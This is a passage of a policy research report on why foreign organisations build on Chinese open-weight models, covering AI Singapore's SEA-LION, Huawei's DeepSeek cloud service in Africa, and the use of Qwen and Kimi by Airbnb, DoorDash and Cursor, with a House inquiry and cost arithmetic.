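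The evidence that Singapore relies on Qwen was strongest in May 2026, when AI Singapore released version 4.5 of SEA-LION. It built the main model on Qwen3.6-27B and kept Qwen's tokenizer. According to the model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore trained the model only by distillation and merging, with no continued pre-training on regional text. The teacher was also a Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters. AI Singapore supplied the examples, which covered English and seven regional languages. It warned users that it had not aligned the model for safety.

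Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced version 4.5 models built on two bases, Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. Anyone who wanted the most capable version 4.5 model therefore had to use the Qwen-based one, which came from Alibaba in almost every respect except the examples the team trained it on. The Hugging Face profile of a colleague, *Tai Ngee Chia*, also lists a "SpecDecoder" for the Qwen model. The name suggests a helper for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, so that it answers faster.

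Four months later AI Singapore did the same with Nvidia. The 30-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of SEA-LION-v4.8 both use Nemotron 3 as their base. The teacher is a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the tokenizer is Nemotron's, and most of the training software is Nvidia's. AI Singapore trained the smaller model on 150 billion more tokens of text and the larger on 33.5 billion. According to the published figures, training both models, including the later stages, took roughly 13,000 GPU-hours in total, about the same as the rule-of-six estimate for the Qwen adaptation alone.

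Each recent SEA-LION model therefore depends heavily on one foreign developer, but the family as a whole does not. AI Singapore can reuse its own work when it changes base models. It trained version 4.5 on a set of examples called SEA-Instruct-2602, then used part of that set for version 4.8. The regional text, SEA-HELM tests and staff experience also do not depend on Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, AI Singapore could keep the Qwen models it has and build new ones on another base, as long as another developer still offered a good one.

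However, changing the base to Nemotron meant starting from a model that was very weak in some languages. AI Singapore's training raised the larger model's score from 4.98 to 31.35 in Burmese and from 21.83 to 56.35 in Tamil, and its average over seven languages from 49.30 to 63.44. The smaller model still scored only 10.61 in Burmese after training. AI Singapore attributes part of the remaining weakness to the tokenizer, which it kept because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the model.

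The report compares the new models only with Nvidia's originals, so it does not show whether they are better or worse than the Qwen-based model from May. It also does not explain why AI Singapore changed supplier. The results list the models as joint work with Nvidia, so Nvidia's close involvement may be one reason. AI Singapore may also have wanted a wider range of suppliers. In a July 2026 answer about American restrictions, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told parliament that it would "maintain access to a range of AI models" from multiple providers.

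### Who uses SEA-LION?

There is much less evidence that the government uses the models than that it funds them. In February 2026 an opposition member of parliament, He Ting Ru, asked whether the S$70 million programme had met its goals and how the government measured its progress. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) gave no usage figures. It named two users: the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the country's central bank) and GoTo, an Indonesian technology company. MDDI said both had used "these LLM families" to develop applications, but did not specify whether the central bank used SEA-LION or MERaLiON, or which base model either organisation's version was built on.

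GoTo's use of SEA-LION is better documented, and it began with a version built on Gemma. Google DeepMind reports that GoTo built Sahabat-AI, a set of models for Indonesian developers, on SEA-LION version 3 and used it in a voice assistant for its ride-hailing and payment services. The assistant was available to the payment app's 38 million monthly users, though Google doesn't say how many tried it. GoTo also had some part in the Qwen version, since AI Singapore's model card lists a GoTo employee on the team.

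Another example is a tool for migrant workers in Thailand. Pereira told GovInsider that SEA-LION had already helped workers there resolve legal disputes. But AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* quotes a UN Women consultant as saying that workers "will be enabled" to file complaints in their own languages, so the project may have been a trial when Pereira described it. Neither account names the base model.

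Singapore's ministries have other models to choose from. The government has run a programme with Meta to help public agencies and small companies build on Llama, as Roy Choudhury reported in *Singapore public officers to use Meta LLM to build AI applications*. In reply to a parliamentary question about DeepSeek, MDDI said it judged technology for public-sector use on factors such as performance, security and resilience, and did not name any approved model. Singapore has paid to develop Qwen-based models, but none of these sources identifies a ministry or agency that runs one in a public service.

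## What does Huawei supply when it sells DeepSeek abroad?

Huawei sells access to DeepSeek's models, which it runs on its own computers and charges for by the token. In its African marketing, Huawei promises that customers' data will stay in their own country, but under its standard contract it processes their questions in China. Nearly all the public information about this business in Africa comes from Huawei, and it doesn't clearly identify any African organisation that uses DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud.

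### From DeepSeek R1 to a menu of models

In May 2025 Huawei Cloud built its South African offer around DeepSeek R1. According to ITWeb, Huawei staff at the Johannesburg workshop cited in the Stanford brief described three ways to use the model: writing careful instructions for it, fine-tuning it, or using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the customer's documents and adds the relevant passages to each question. Huawei also offered databases, computing power and ready-made tools, including one that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries.

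Huawei already had its own language model, Pangu. *Delayed roll-out of public cloud was strategic, says Huawei* (Tredger, 2025) notes that the company said in June 2024 it could launch Pangu in South Africa if there was enough demand. DeepSeek gave Huawei a much more famous product to sell. Rex Lei, president of Huawei Cloud in sub-Saharan Africa, told the workshop that DeepSeek had reached almost 100 million registered users "in a very short time".

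A year later Huawei was promoting a simpler product, Model as a Service (MaaS), which offers API access to a choice of models. ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud introduces MaaS to SA developers* (2026), an item from Huawei's press office, describes a Johannesburg workshop where staff presented DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen side by side. They said a developer could switch to the service in five minutes because it accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's.

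By October 2026, Huawei Cloud's built-in models included three DeepSeek V4 models, three versions of GLM and the Qwen3 series, according to its manual *Viewing a Built-in Model in Model Square*. The manual lists only Chinese and English as supported languages for each, though Qwen3 supports more. Huawei promises in its African marketing that its assistants understand Hausa and Swahili, but it has published no test results for African languages with that promise.

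### One request from Johannesburg

Suppose an insurer in Johannesburg uses the service to summarise claims. A clerk pastes a claim into the insurer's software and asks for a summary. The software sends the request to Huawei's API with a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. Huawei checks the key, passes the text to a machine that holds DeepSeek's weights, counts the tokens and returns the summary.

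| Step | Control of the data | Control of the software | Control of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk submits the claim | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, or Huawei if the insurer rents its servers |
| The request travels to Huawei | Insurer, if the encryption works | Insurer and Huawei, one at each end | Telecoms companies |
| The model writes the summary | Huawei, on the insurer's instructions | Huawei, using DeepSeek's weights | Huawei |
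| The summary comes back | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, or Huawei if the insurer rents its servers |

DeepSeek itself need not handle the request at any point. Its contribution is the file of weights, which Huawei already has.

Whether the encryption protects the claim depends partly on the insurer's programmers. One sample program in Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Standard API V1*, a manual for an older version of the connection, includes a line that turns off the check that the server is really Huawei's. If a programmer copied that line, someone on the network could pose as Huawei and read the claim.

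The model that generates the summary probably runs in Hong Kong. The same manual, updated in July 2026, lists four DeepSeek models from the V3 and R1 generations and gives Hong Kong as the only region that serves them. The October manual for the newer models uses Hong Kong as its example but doesn't specify whether other regions also offer them.

ITWeb's *The era of intelligence consumption* (2026), a Huawei marketing piece from 19 May, instead promises African customers that "data stays in-country, inference is not retained", and presents this as complying with the data protection laws of South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Six days later Huawei issued a version of its contract, preserved in Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement History Version* (2026), under which it processes customers' questions and the model's answers in the People's Republic of China. The clause is unchanged in the July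 version, Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement*. Hong Kong is part of the People's Republic, so the contract is consistent with the manuals, but it would also allow Huawei to process the text on the mainland.

Huawei does promise in the contract to delete the text it processes as soon as the model has answered and not to train models on it without the customer's permission, though the insurer has no obvious way to check. The contract makes the customer responsible for complying with the rules on sending data across borders. The insurer would therefore have to remove names and other personal details from each claim or, if it couldn't, find a legal basis for sending them to China.

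The contract allows separate agreements for customers who buy offline or through one of Huawei's partners, and a bank or ministry could use one to require local processing. An insurer on the standard terms could still keep its archive and software in Huawei's South African data centre. Only the text of each request would have to leave the country, but with retrieval-augmented generation that text includes passages from the insurer's files.

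### Whose chips?

Huawei makes its own AI chips, called Ascend. On the product page for its token service, *Instant Access to Best-in-Class Models, All in One Place*, Huawei Cloud advertises the service as "Powered by CloudMatrix", the company's system for linking large numbers of Ascend chips. The insurer's summary is therefore almost certainly generated on Ascend chips rather than Nvidia's.

Huawei's engineers and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, spent the Lunar New Year holidays of 2025 putting DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on Huawei's Ascend cloud service, Jiang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Huawei claimed that the models then performed as well as they did on "global premium" chips. Three months later, SiliconFlow was one of Huawei's three customer success stories at the Johannesburg workshop, so at least one of those customers had also helped build the product.

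There is less evidence about which AI chips Huawei has in Africa. When Huawei opened its South African data centre in March 2019, it said the facility used its own high-performance chips and network equipment, according to TechCentral's *Huawei Cloud now available in South Africa* (2019), but that was long before anyone was selling DeepSeek. In July 2025 Huawei Cloud announced the CloudMatrix 384 system at a South African event, but the announcement doesn't show that it had installed one there.

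### What the contract rules out

Huawei's standard contract allows fewer uses than its advertising suggests. Customers registered outside Hong Kong must be businesses, and they may use the service for internal purposes such as processing company documents or helping staff. The insurer's clerk could use it under these terms. The terms apparently don't cover a chatbot for the insurer's customers, or the online shopping recommendations and virtual music personalities that Huawei suggests in its May 2026 marketing.

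Customers also may not use the model's output for automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights or interests, although Huawei's marketing to them promises "self-deciding digital employees". A person must review the output before anyone uses it, so the clerk could read a summary and then decide a claim, but the insurer could not let the model reject claims by itself.

Huawei can withdraw a model for business reasons, because a regulator requires it, or because the developer changes its prices or ends the collaboration. It normally gives recent users 30 days' notice and may then reduce how many requests they can send. Huawei Cloud's *Legal Clauses*, its general customer agreement, also allows it to suspend a customer's access if a government authority requires it, but doesn't specify which government. The customer bears the cost of any interruption to its business.

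Because of these terms, an African company that relies on the service needs a second supplier or its own copy of the weights. Cloud contracts often contain such terms, so they aren't evidence that Huawei plans to cut anyone off. The general agreement also forbids customers from using the service to test its performance or publish the results, so a customer who checked Huawei's claims about speed and value would risk breaching the contract.

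### Why Huawei can sell DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed material, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence. Huawei could therefore sell access to R1 without seeking further permission from DeepSeek or paying it a fee. The licence for V3, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier, in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

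Huawei and DeepSeek nevertheless have a closer relationship than the licence requires. Huawei began working with High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, in about 2023, according to an October 2025 Bloomberg feature excerpted by OODA Loop. Huawei's contract also refers to collaborations with model providers, which either Huawei or the provider might end. Neither Huawei nor DeepSeek has disclosed whether DeepSeek gets a share of Huawei's revenue.

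Through Huawei, DeepSeek gains customers it would struggle to reach by itself, and Huawei has something to sell on the networks and data centres it has spent two decades building. ADF (2025), a magazine published by the American military's Africa Command, reports that Huawei has supplied data centres, 5G networks and fibre-optic cables across Africa. By February 2025 it had six cloud data centres there, after adding sites in Egypt and Nigeria, according to ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud expands footprint to lead new era of African digitisation* (2025), another item from Huawei's press office.

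Huawei told Tredger that its public cloud business in South Africa had grown more than sixteenfold since 2019 and was among the top three there, with Microsoft's and Google's. It gave no revenue figure, and if the business was very small in 2019, it may still be small. But Huawei also sells through local telecoms companies, which build its cloud into their own services. A company that already gets its internet connection and storage from one of them could add DeepSeek without looking for a new supplier.

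The token service also lets Huawei earn money abroad from Ascend chips without exporting them. A request from Johannesburg can run on a chip in Hong Kong, and the customer never has to buy, import or maintain hardware. Huawei markets this as an advantage for Africa, where electricity is unreliable and AI specialists are scarce. It warns companies against the "prosperity trap" of owning servers and compares paying by the token to buying prepaid airtime. The advice makes sense for a small company that sends only occasional requests, but it also steers customers away from running the open weights themselves.

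In a passage quoted by Tseng, Bloomberg's reporters interpret the Chinese companies' efforts to win over African start-ups as a long-term bid for customers, soft power and data, so immediate profit may not be the main aim. For the token service, data is the least convincing of these motives, because Huawei has promised not to keep customers' text or train on it.

### What it costs and why people buy

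The most recent public price list for the service, Huawei Cloud's *ModelArts Studio (MaaS) Text Dialog Model*, dates from October 2025. It lists DeepSeek-V3.1 at $0.54 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens. If the insurer summarised 10,000 claims a month, with 3,000 tokens in each claim and 300 in each summary, it would pay about $16 for input and $5 for output, a trivial amount compared with a clerk's wages.

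Huawei's claims about its price advantage are not quite consistent. At the May 2026 workshop, Calvin Huang, its head of cloud solution sales in South Africa, said its models' cost was "more than tenfold better" than that of closed ones, a saving of over 90%. The ITWeb article that quotes him also cites savings of up to 60%. The difference may come from costs other than tokens, but the article doesn't explain it or name the closed models.

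DeepSeek's own price advantage has shrunk. In August 2026 it raised the peak-hour price of a million output tokens from V4-Flash from $0.28 to $1.32, and set the price for V4-Pro at $3, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Fable went from costing about 57 times as much as V4-Pro in July to about 17 times as much. Because the weights are open, Huawei can charge less than DeepSeek for the same model, although it still has to pay for chips and electricity.

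African founders mostly cite price as their reason for using DeepSeek. In an interview posted on Dailymotion, a reporter who had spoken to the Nigerian founder of an e-learning company said the founder was paying about $2,700 a month to use DeepSeek, 78% less than the roughly $12,500 that the OpenAI equivalent would have cost. The reporter doesn't say whether the company used DeepSeek's API, Huawei's cloud or its own copy of the weights. The head of Qhala, the Nairobi company that hosted Huawei's presentation, said DeepSeek had "a really, really low price point", according to a Bloomberg quote reprinted in Africa Briefing's *DeepSeek takes cheap AI across Africa* (2025).

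Adopters also like being able to adapt the model, which the reporter in the interview mentioned immediately after price. According to Fortune (2026), free downloads and the option of running models on local hardware have won over developers with few resources, particularly outside the United States and Europe. Developers don't need Huawei to download a model or run it locally.

None of these founders mentions local data centres, existing Huawei equipment or financing as a reason. Huawei stresses the first two in its marketing, and they could matter more to banks and ministries than to start-ups. But there is no comparable testimony from banks or ministries. There is also no public evidence that Huawei or a Chinese bank has lent an African customer money to buy DeepSeek.

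ADF reports that James Ong'ang'a, founder of the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, avoided DeepSeek because it stored users' data where the Chinese government could access it, and preferred Western open models that run on the user's own device. His objection applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, but not to a DeepSeek model run on the user's own device.

In the Dailymotion interview, the reporter also says that biometric systems in Nigeria and Kenya stopped working when Chinese companies cut access to AI models during China's university entrance exams. The reporter doesn't name the systems or their supplier, so the outage can't be attributed to Huawei or DeepSeek.

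### Who are the customers?

Huawei's publicity mentions several well-known African organisations without saying that they use DeepSeek. The 2026 workshop drew more than 60 developers, including people from the mobile operator Vodacom, the South African government's IT agency SITA, and the technology companies Inzalo and Altron. Huawei calls the participants "key customers and core ecosystem partners", but they could be customers for servers or storage. Its marketing article from the same month mentions fraud detection for the payment service M-Pesa and customer service at Standard Bank, but as examples of needs Huawei says it understands rather than contracts it has won.

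The closest thing to a named user is ULearn, an education platform. ITWeb lists a video in which Neil Cummings discusses how DeepSeek could improve education and what ULearn offers. The video's tags include Huawei Cloud. This suggests a connection between the three but doesn't establish that ULearn runs DeepSeek, let alone on Huawei's machines.

Government interest is just as hard to determine. South Africa's science ministry signed a letter of intent with Huawei in 2025 on cloud computing, AI and next-generation networks, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026). The letter is not a purchase, and the announced areas of cooperation don't include any particular model.

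The evidence looks stronger than it is because some of it is repeated. TechCabal (2026), an African technology site, ran Huawei's marketing article one day after ITWeb did. The contract, manuals and price list are more useful because they show what a customer would get, but they don't show how many customers there are. Bloomberg did the main independent reporting, and the users it found are start-ups that could have obtained DeepSeek without Huawei. African customers may well be paying Huawei for the service without either side having publicised it.

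### Southeast Asia and the Malaysian announcement

Huawei launched the token service across Southeast Asia in April 2026. The Jakarta launch covered DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM and focused on answering questions and writing code, according to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific*. Huawei's own announcement listed cloud regions in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Hong Kong. The standard contract assigns processing to China in these regions too, so choosing a nearby region doesn't guarantee that inference runs there.

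A Malaysian project announced on 19 May 2025 would instead have put the Ascend chips inside the customer's country. Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said Malaysia would be the first country to deploy Huawei's Ascend-powered AI servers on a national scale. It would have 3,000 units by 2026, and DeepSeek would make one of its models available. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the announcement as proof that a complete Chinese package of chips and models had arrived abroad.

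The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, Bloomberg reported. Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Malaysia's trade ministry then said that the project was a private initiative by a local company, Skyvast, and had no government backing.

The timing suggests American pressure, since Washington had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips could break its export rules. But the Malaysian government never confirmed this, and a junior minister may have presented a company's plan as national policy. Either way, the announcement is not evidence that Malaysia adopted DeepSeek. Huawei's statement also does not establish whether Skyvast had obtained chips through someone else, or later did so.

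Huawei remained in Malaysia. In an April 2026 announcement, reproduced by the Telecoms Chamber, it mentioned a "local cloud" that it had built there with partners. It didn't name the partners or connect this cloud with the previous year's project.

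## Why do companies outside China build on Chinese models?

Companies that build on Chinese models mostly say they chose them because the models do a particular job well enough and cost less. Many also want to modify a model or choose where it runs. Any open-weight model would let them do that, but in 2026 few Western ones performed nearly as well as the best closed models.

The three best-documented cases are the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Many of the details come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

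### Airbnb's customer service

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen for at least two jobs. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the models run on a service provider's computers in the United States. Airbnb told the committees that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none, so Qwen's developer, Alibaba, earns nothing from Airbnb's use of the models.

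Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He called Qwen fast and cheap, and said Airbnb also used OpenAI's newest models, but seldom in its live service because faster and cheaper ones were available. Airbnb was using 13 models at the time, including some from OpenAI and Google, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

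That article also mentions Chesky's remark that ChatGPT wasn't quite ready for Airbnb's needs. He was apparently talking about a possible link between ChatGPT and the Airbnb app, which is the subject of the Bloomberg headline that the committees cite. The article makes the remark sound like a reason for choosing Qwen for customer service.

Airbnb later said that it used only a limited number of open models, but the committees' November report still describes Qwen as running both services. Airbnb seems to have changed its public statements about Qwen more than its use of the model.

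### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026, Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code for Cursor users. Anysphere said it performed about as well as leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, Jones reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). The company disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi only after an independent developer had identified the base model.

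The only clear change after the criticism is that Anysphere's technical report now names the Chinese base model. There is no public sign that the company replaced the model in response.

A likely reason Anysphere chose Kimi is that it wanted a model it could retrain and sell under its own name. That required an open-weight model good enough at coding to compete with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anysphere's claim about cost and performance explains why a programmer might choose Composer 2, but not why Anysphere chose Kimi.

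The published findings give less detail about where Composer 2 runs than about where Airbnb's models run. The committees' statement about not paying Chinese developers covers only Airbnb and DoorDash, so it does not show whether Anysphere pays Moonshot.

### DoorDash's code reviewer

DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses AI to look for mistakes in more than 10,000 proposed code changes a week. In *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to* (2026), Yarger and Rogal explain that engineers learn to ignore reviewers that make too many generic comments. Their system therefore has a "scout" model mark suspicious places in the code before two reviewers examine them closely, according to a summary on daily.dev.

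On 6 July 2026, DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang announced that the system now sent lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery, Fang said this let the company introduce open-weight models without lowering code quality. A cheap model suits the scout's role because the reviewers can discard its false alarms. Mistakes it misses are more serious, because the reviewers may never look at that part of the code.

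DoorDash tested combinations of models on 105 cases, using its own benchmark, DashBench. It measured recall, the share of real mistakes that the system finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Critical mistakes counted eight times as much as minor ones. The previous combination, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scout and Claude Opus 4.8 as reviewer, found 504 real problems and had a weighted recall of 53.6%. Of the combinations tested, Kimi and Fable together had the highest recall and the best F1 score, which combines recall and precision.

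DoorDash also said that the new pair cost less. However, it had replaced both models, so the stronger reviewer may account for much or all of the improvement in quality. The result shows that Kimi was good enough to be the scout, but not that it was better than Sonnet. DoorDash got its highest precision from GPT 5.5 with Composer 2.5, a later version of Cursor's model, as the scout.

DoorDash used Chinese models for more than code review. It told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, since $5,000 rents one GPU for about 83 days at $2.50 an hour. DoorDash said it could take up to six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but that it could replace the models in most other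 uses almost immediately.

Like Airbnb, DoorDash said it had paid no Chinese developer, so it can't be buying access to Kimi from Moonshot and presumably runs the weights itself or uses a host outside China. When the committees wrote to it in July, a spokesperson said the company supported American leadership in AI and wanted more than just the largest companies to benefit, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026). DoorDash has not announced that it will stop using Kimi.

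### How the House investigated

Two House committee chairmen, Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Garbarino of Homeland Security, opened the investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. In the Airbnb letter, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee made eight requests for information. They asked which Chinese models Airbnb used and where each one ran. They also asked for its internal comparisons with other models, any security tests, and its communications with Chinese developers. Airbnb had two weeks to send the documents and another week to brief the committees' staff in person.

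The chairmen added DoorDash to their inquiry on 31 July, after Fang's announcement. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee asked the company for a list of every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025, its DashBench methods and results, each model's monthly token use and costs, and any plans to replace the models.

All three companies provided documents and briefings. In the foreword to their 20 November report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen say they also received classified briefings, consulted developers of leading AI models and held closed meetings with officials, industry representatives and academics. Some of those developers compete with the Chinese models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

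The committees concluded that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download the weights without paying the developer, so its spending on Chinese suppliers is a poor measure of its use. The committees found that companies were adopting the models for their cost, customisability and performance, which was close to that of the best American models. They wrote that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands".

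The three cases are better evidence of why companies use Chinese models than of how widespread that use is. Each company had already attracted attention for using a Chinese model, so they are not a representative sample, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The companies also had an incentive to play down their dependence, for instance by saying they could switch quickly. But the committees had access to internal records, and their account of where Airbnb's models run is much more specific than Chesky's public comments.

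Two Republican chairmen with a stated policy aim produced the report. The senior Democrats on the committees received copies of the letters but didn't sign them. The chairmen wrote to DoorDash that federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American open-weight alternatives. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the same passage with "reduce" in place of "scrutinize". The finding that American alternatives are inadequate also supports the chairmen's recommendation for a national programme to build them.

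The lawmakers nevertheless came to describe the companies' motives more sympathetically. In April they told Airbnb that companies using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By July they accepted that open weights could reduce some risks to data and some dependence on suppliers, and that companies had practical reasons for using them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.

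### What a million tokens costs

A company that downloads a model pays nothing per token to the developer, but it still has to pay for computers. If it rents a GPU by the hour, the basic calculation is:

cost per million tokens = hourly GPU price ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

Suppose a GPU costs $2.50 an hour and produces 49 tokens a second for one user. That is 176,400 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $14.

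Serving many users at once makes this much cheaper. For each new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, and with only one user it spends most of its time reading weights. Once it has read a set of weights, it can use them to calculate the next token for many users. Each user may get a slightly slower answer, but the total output rises steeply. The speeds for 10 and 50 users below are assumptions meant to illustrate the effect.

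| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 176,400 | $14.17 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.62 million | $1.54 |
| 50 | 30 | 5.4 million | $0.46 |

The saving has a limit, because each conversation takes up memory and the GPU eventually runs out of memory or computing capacity. The saving also depends on steady demand. If the GPU serves 50 users for a tenth of the day and is idle for the rest, the rent stays the same, so the cost rises from $0.46 to $4.63.

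Larger models need more hardware. LLM Stats' *Kimi Code Bench v2* lists Kimi K2.7 Code at one trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis notes that it has the same architecture as the K2.6 model that DoorDash uses. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model would take up about 500 GB and need about eight GPUs with 80 GB each. At $2.50 per GPU per hour, they would cost $20 an hour.

LLM Stats lists Kimi K2.7 Code's API price as $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. To match that output price on its own eight GPUs, a company would have to generate five million tokens an hour, or about 1,390 a second. At 49 tokens a second per user, that means serving 28 users at once, all day and night. A small company would usually do better to buy access from a provider that already has that many customers.

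Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens in the summer of 2026, 12.5 times as much as Kimi K2.7 Code. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries were 200 tokens long, the day's output would total 50 million tokens and cost $2,500 at Fable's price or $200 at Kimi's. Input would probably add a lot to both bills, because a support case is much longer than its summary.

Fable is an expensive choice for such a simple job, though. Airbnb would more likely compare Qwen with a smaller American model, which would narrow the price gap. Prices per token can also mislead, since models split text differently and some use many more tokens to finish the same task. DoorDash's comparison is more useful here because the company measured the cost of running a whole review system on its own work.

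### Which reasons are specific to Chinese models?

Some of these advantages come from having the weights and others from the particular models on offer.

| Reason | Example | Specific to Chinese models? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | DoorDash's use of Kimi for simpler work | Partly |
| Freedom to modify | Anysphere's Composer 2 | No |
| Control of data | Airbnb's use of American servers | No |
| Speed | Airbnb's customer service | No |
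| Permissive licences | Airbnb and DoorDash paying no Chinese developer | No |
| Few comparable Western open models | Anysphere's need for a strong coding model | Yes |

Low prices are only partly specific to Chinese models. Anyone may host an open-weight model if its licence allows it, and hosts compete with one another without having to recover the cost of training. An American open model of the same size and similar design can therefore be just as cheap to run. Chinese developers have differed by offering unusually capable models at these prices. The House chairmen attribute this partly to state support, writing that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while relying on state investors and subsidised computing.

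The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by distillation. In July 2026 a White House official said Moonshot had used Fable in developing Kimi K3, a newer model than the one in DoorDash's code reviewer. If that is right, American research helped make a cheaper competitor possible. The chairmen acknowledge in the DoorDash letter that evidence of unauthorised distillation wouldn't by itself show that a model was defective.

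Control of data explains why a company would choose open weights, but not why it would choose Chinese ones. Airbnb avoids sending guests' messages to China by running Qwen on American servers, but an American model would not have posed that risk. For a small company, running a model itself gives the most control but can cost more than an API if it has few users. Using a provider in the United States, as Airbnb does, lets a company share hardware with other customers while keeping its data away from the Chinese developer.

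A model's speed depends mainly on its size, its design and the hardware it runs on. Smaller models usually answer faster because the GPU has fewer weights to read for each token. Chesky's phrase "fast and cheap" describes what Airbnb wanted, but closed models can be fast too, so the phrase doesn't show that only a Chinese model could provide it.

Chinese companies often use permissive licences, and according to The Decoder, Baidu decided to publish models in 2025 because of competition from successful open models with such licences. But Western developers can offer the same terms, and some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to make separate agreements.

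The German engineering group Siemens said it wanted "flexibility" and used models from DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside others from American labs, Nvidia and France's Mistral, according to 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a *Financial Times* article. DoorDash similarly mixed suppliers within a single system. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek V4. Its founder said the switch had saved millions of dollars and improved performance in many of the company's main uses.

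### The Western alternatives

American and European developers also publish open models. In 2026, Google released Gemma 4 and Nvidia released new Nemotron 3 models, and AI Singapore has built on both. The Decoder reported that Mistral, a European developer, had the only non-Chinese open model in the top 25 of the leaderboard that the Stanford brief used in December 2025.

These releases had not closed the gap by late 2026. In August, the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) rated open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia below Chinese ones in coding, agent tasks and general intelligence tests. The House committees reported in November that the best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking they had reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

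The best Chinese open models were also close to the leading closed ones in some tests. In a coding test published in August by the web software project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, while Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 each succeeded in 57. A one-run difference is too small to show which model is better, and a company choosing between Kimi and Fable for this kind of work would have had good reason to compare their prices.

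*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, praises the progress of Nemotron and two American start-ups, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab. But it argues that American developers need a lawful way to learn from the best closed models as well as better base models. It suggests that the leading labs sell other Western companies the right to train on their models' outputs. Chinese models are already useful to American developers. When Thinking Machines Lab released its tool for customising open models in 2025, the tool included eight Qwen models, The Wire China reported.

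The shortage of strong Western models explains Cursor's choice better than Airbnb's. Anysphere was competing with the best coding models, so it could lose customers if its base model was even slightly weaker. Airbnb needed a quick, inexpensive model for customer service and summaries. American open models already did well among mid-sized models, where they led Chinese ones in downloads in May 2026, and one of them might have been good enough. Airbnb has not published a comparison that would show whether Qwen was clearly better or just more convenient.

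## Does the risk of losing American models explain the choice?

The best-documented adopters chose Chinese models before June 2026, when the US government first used export controls to take a working AI model off the market. That action can't explain their choices, although older worries about American power may have played a part. Foreign leaders mostly responded to the removal by calling for models of their own or for continued access to American ones. Some companies did turn to Chinese models that summer, but costs were also rising, which may explain the switch.

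### Eighteen days in June

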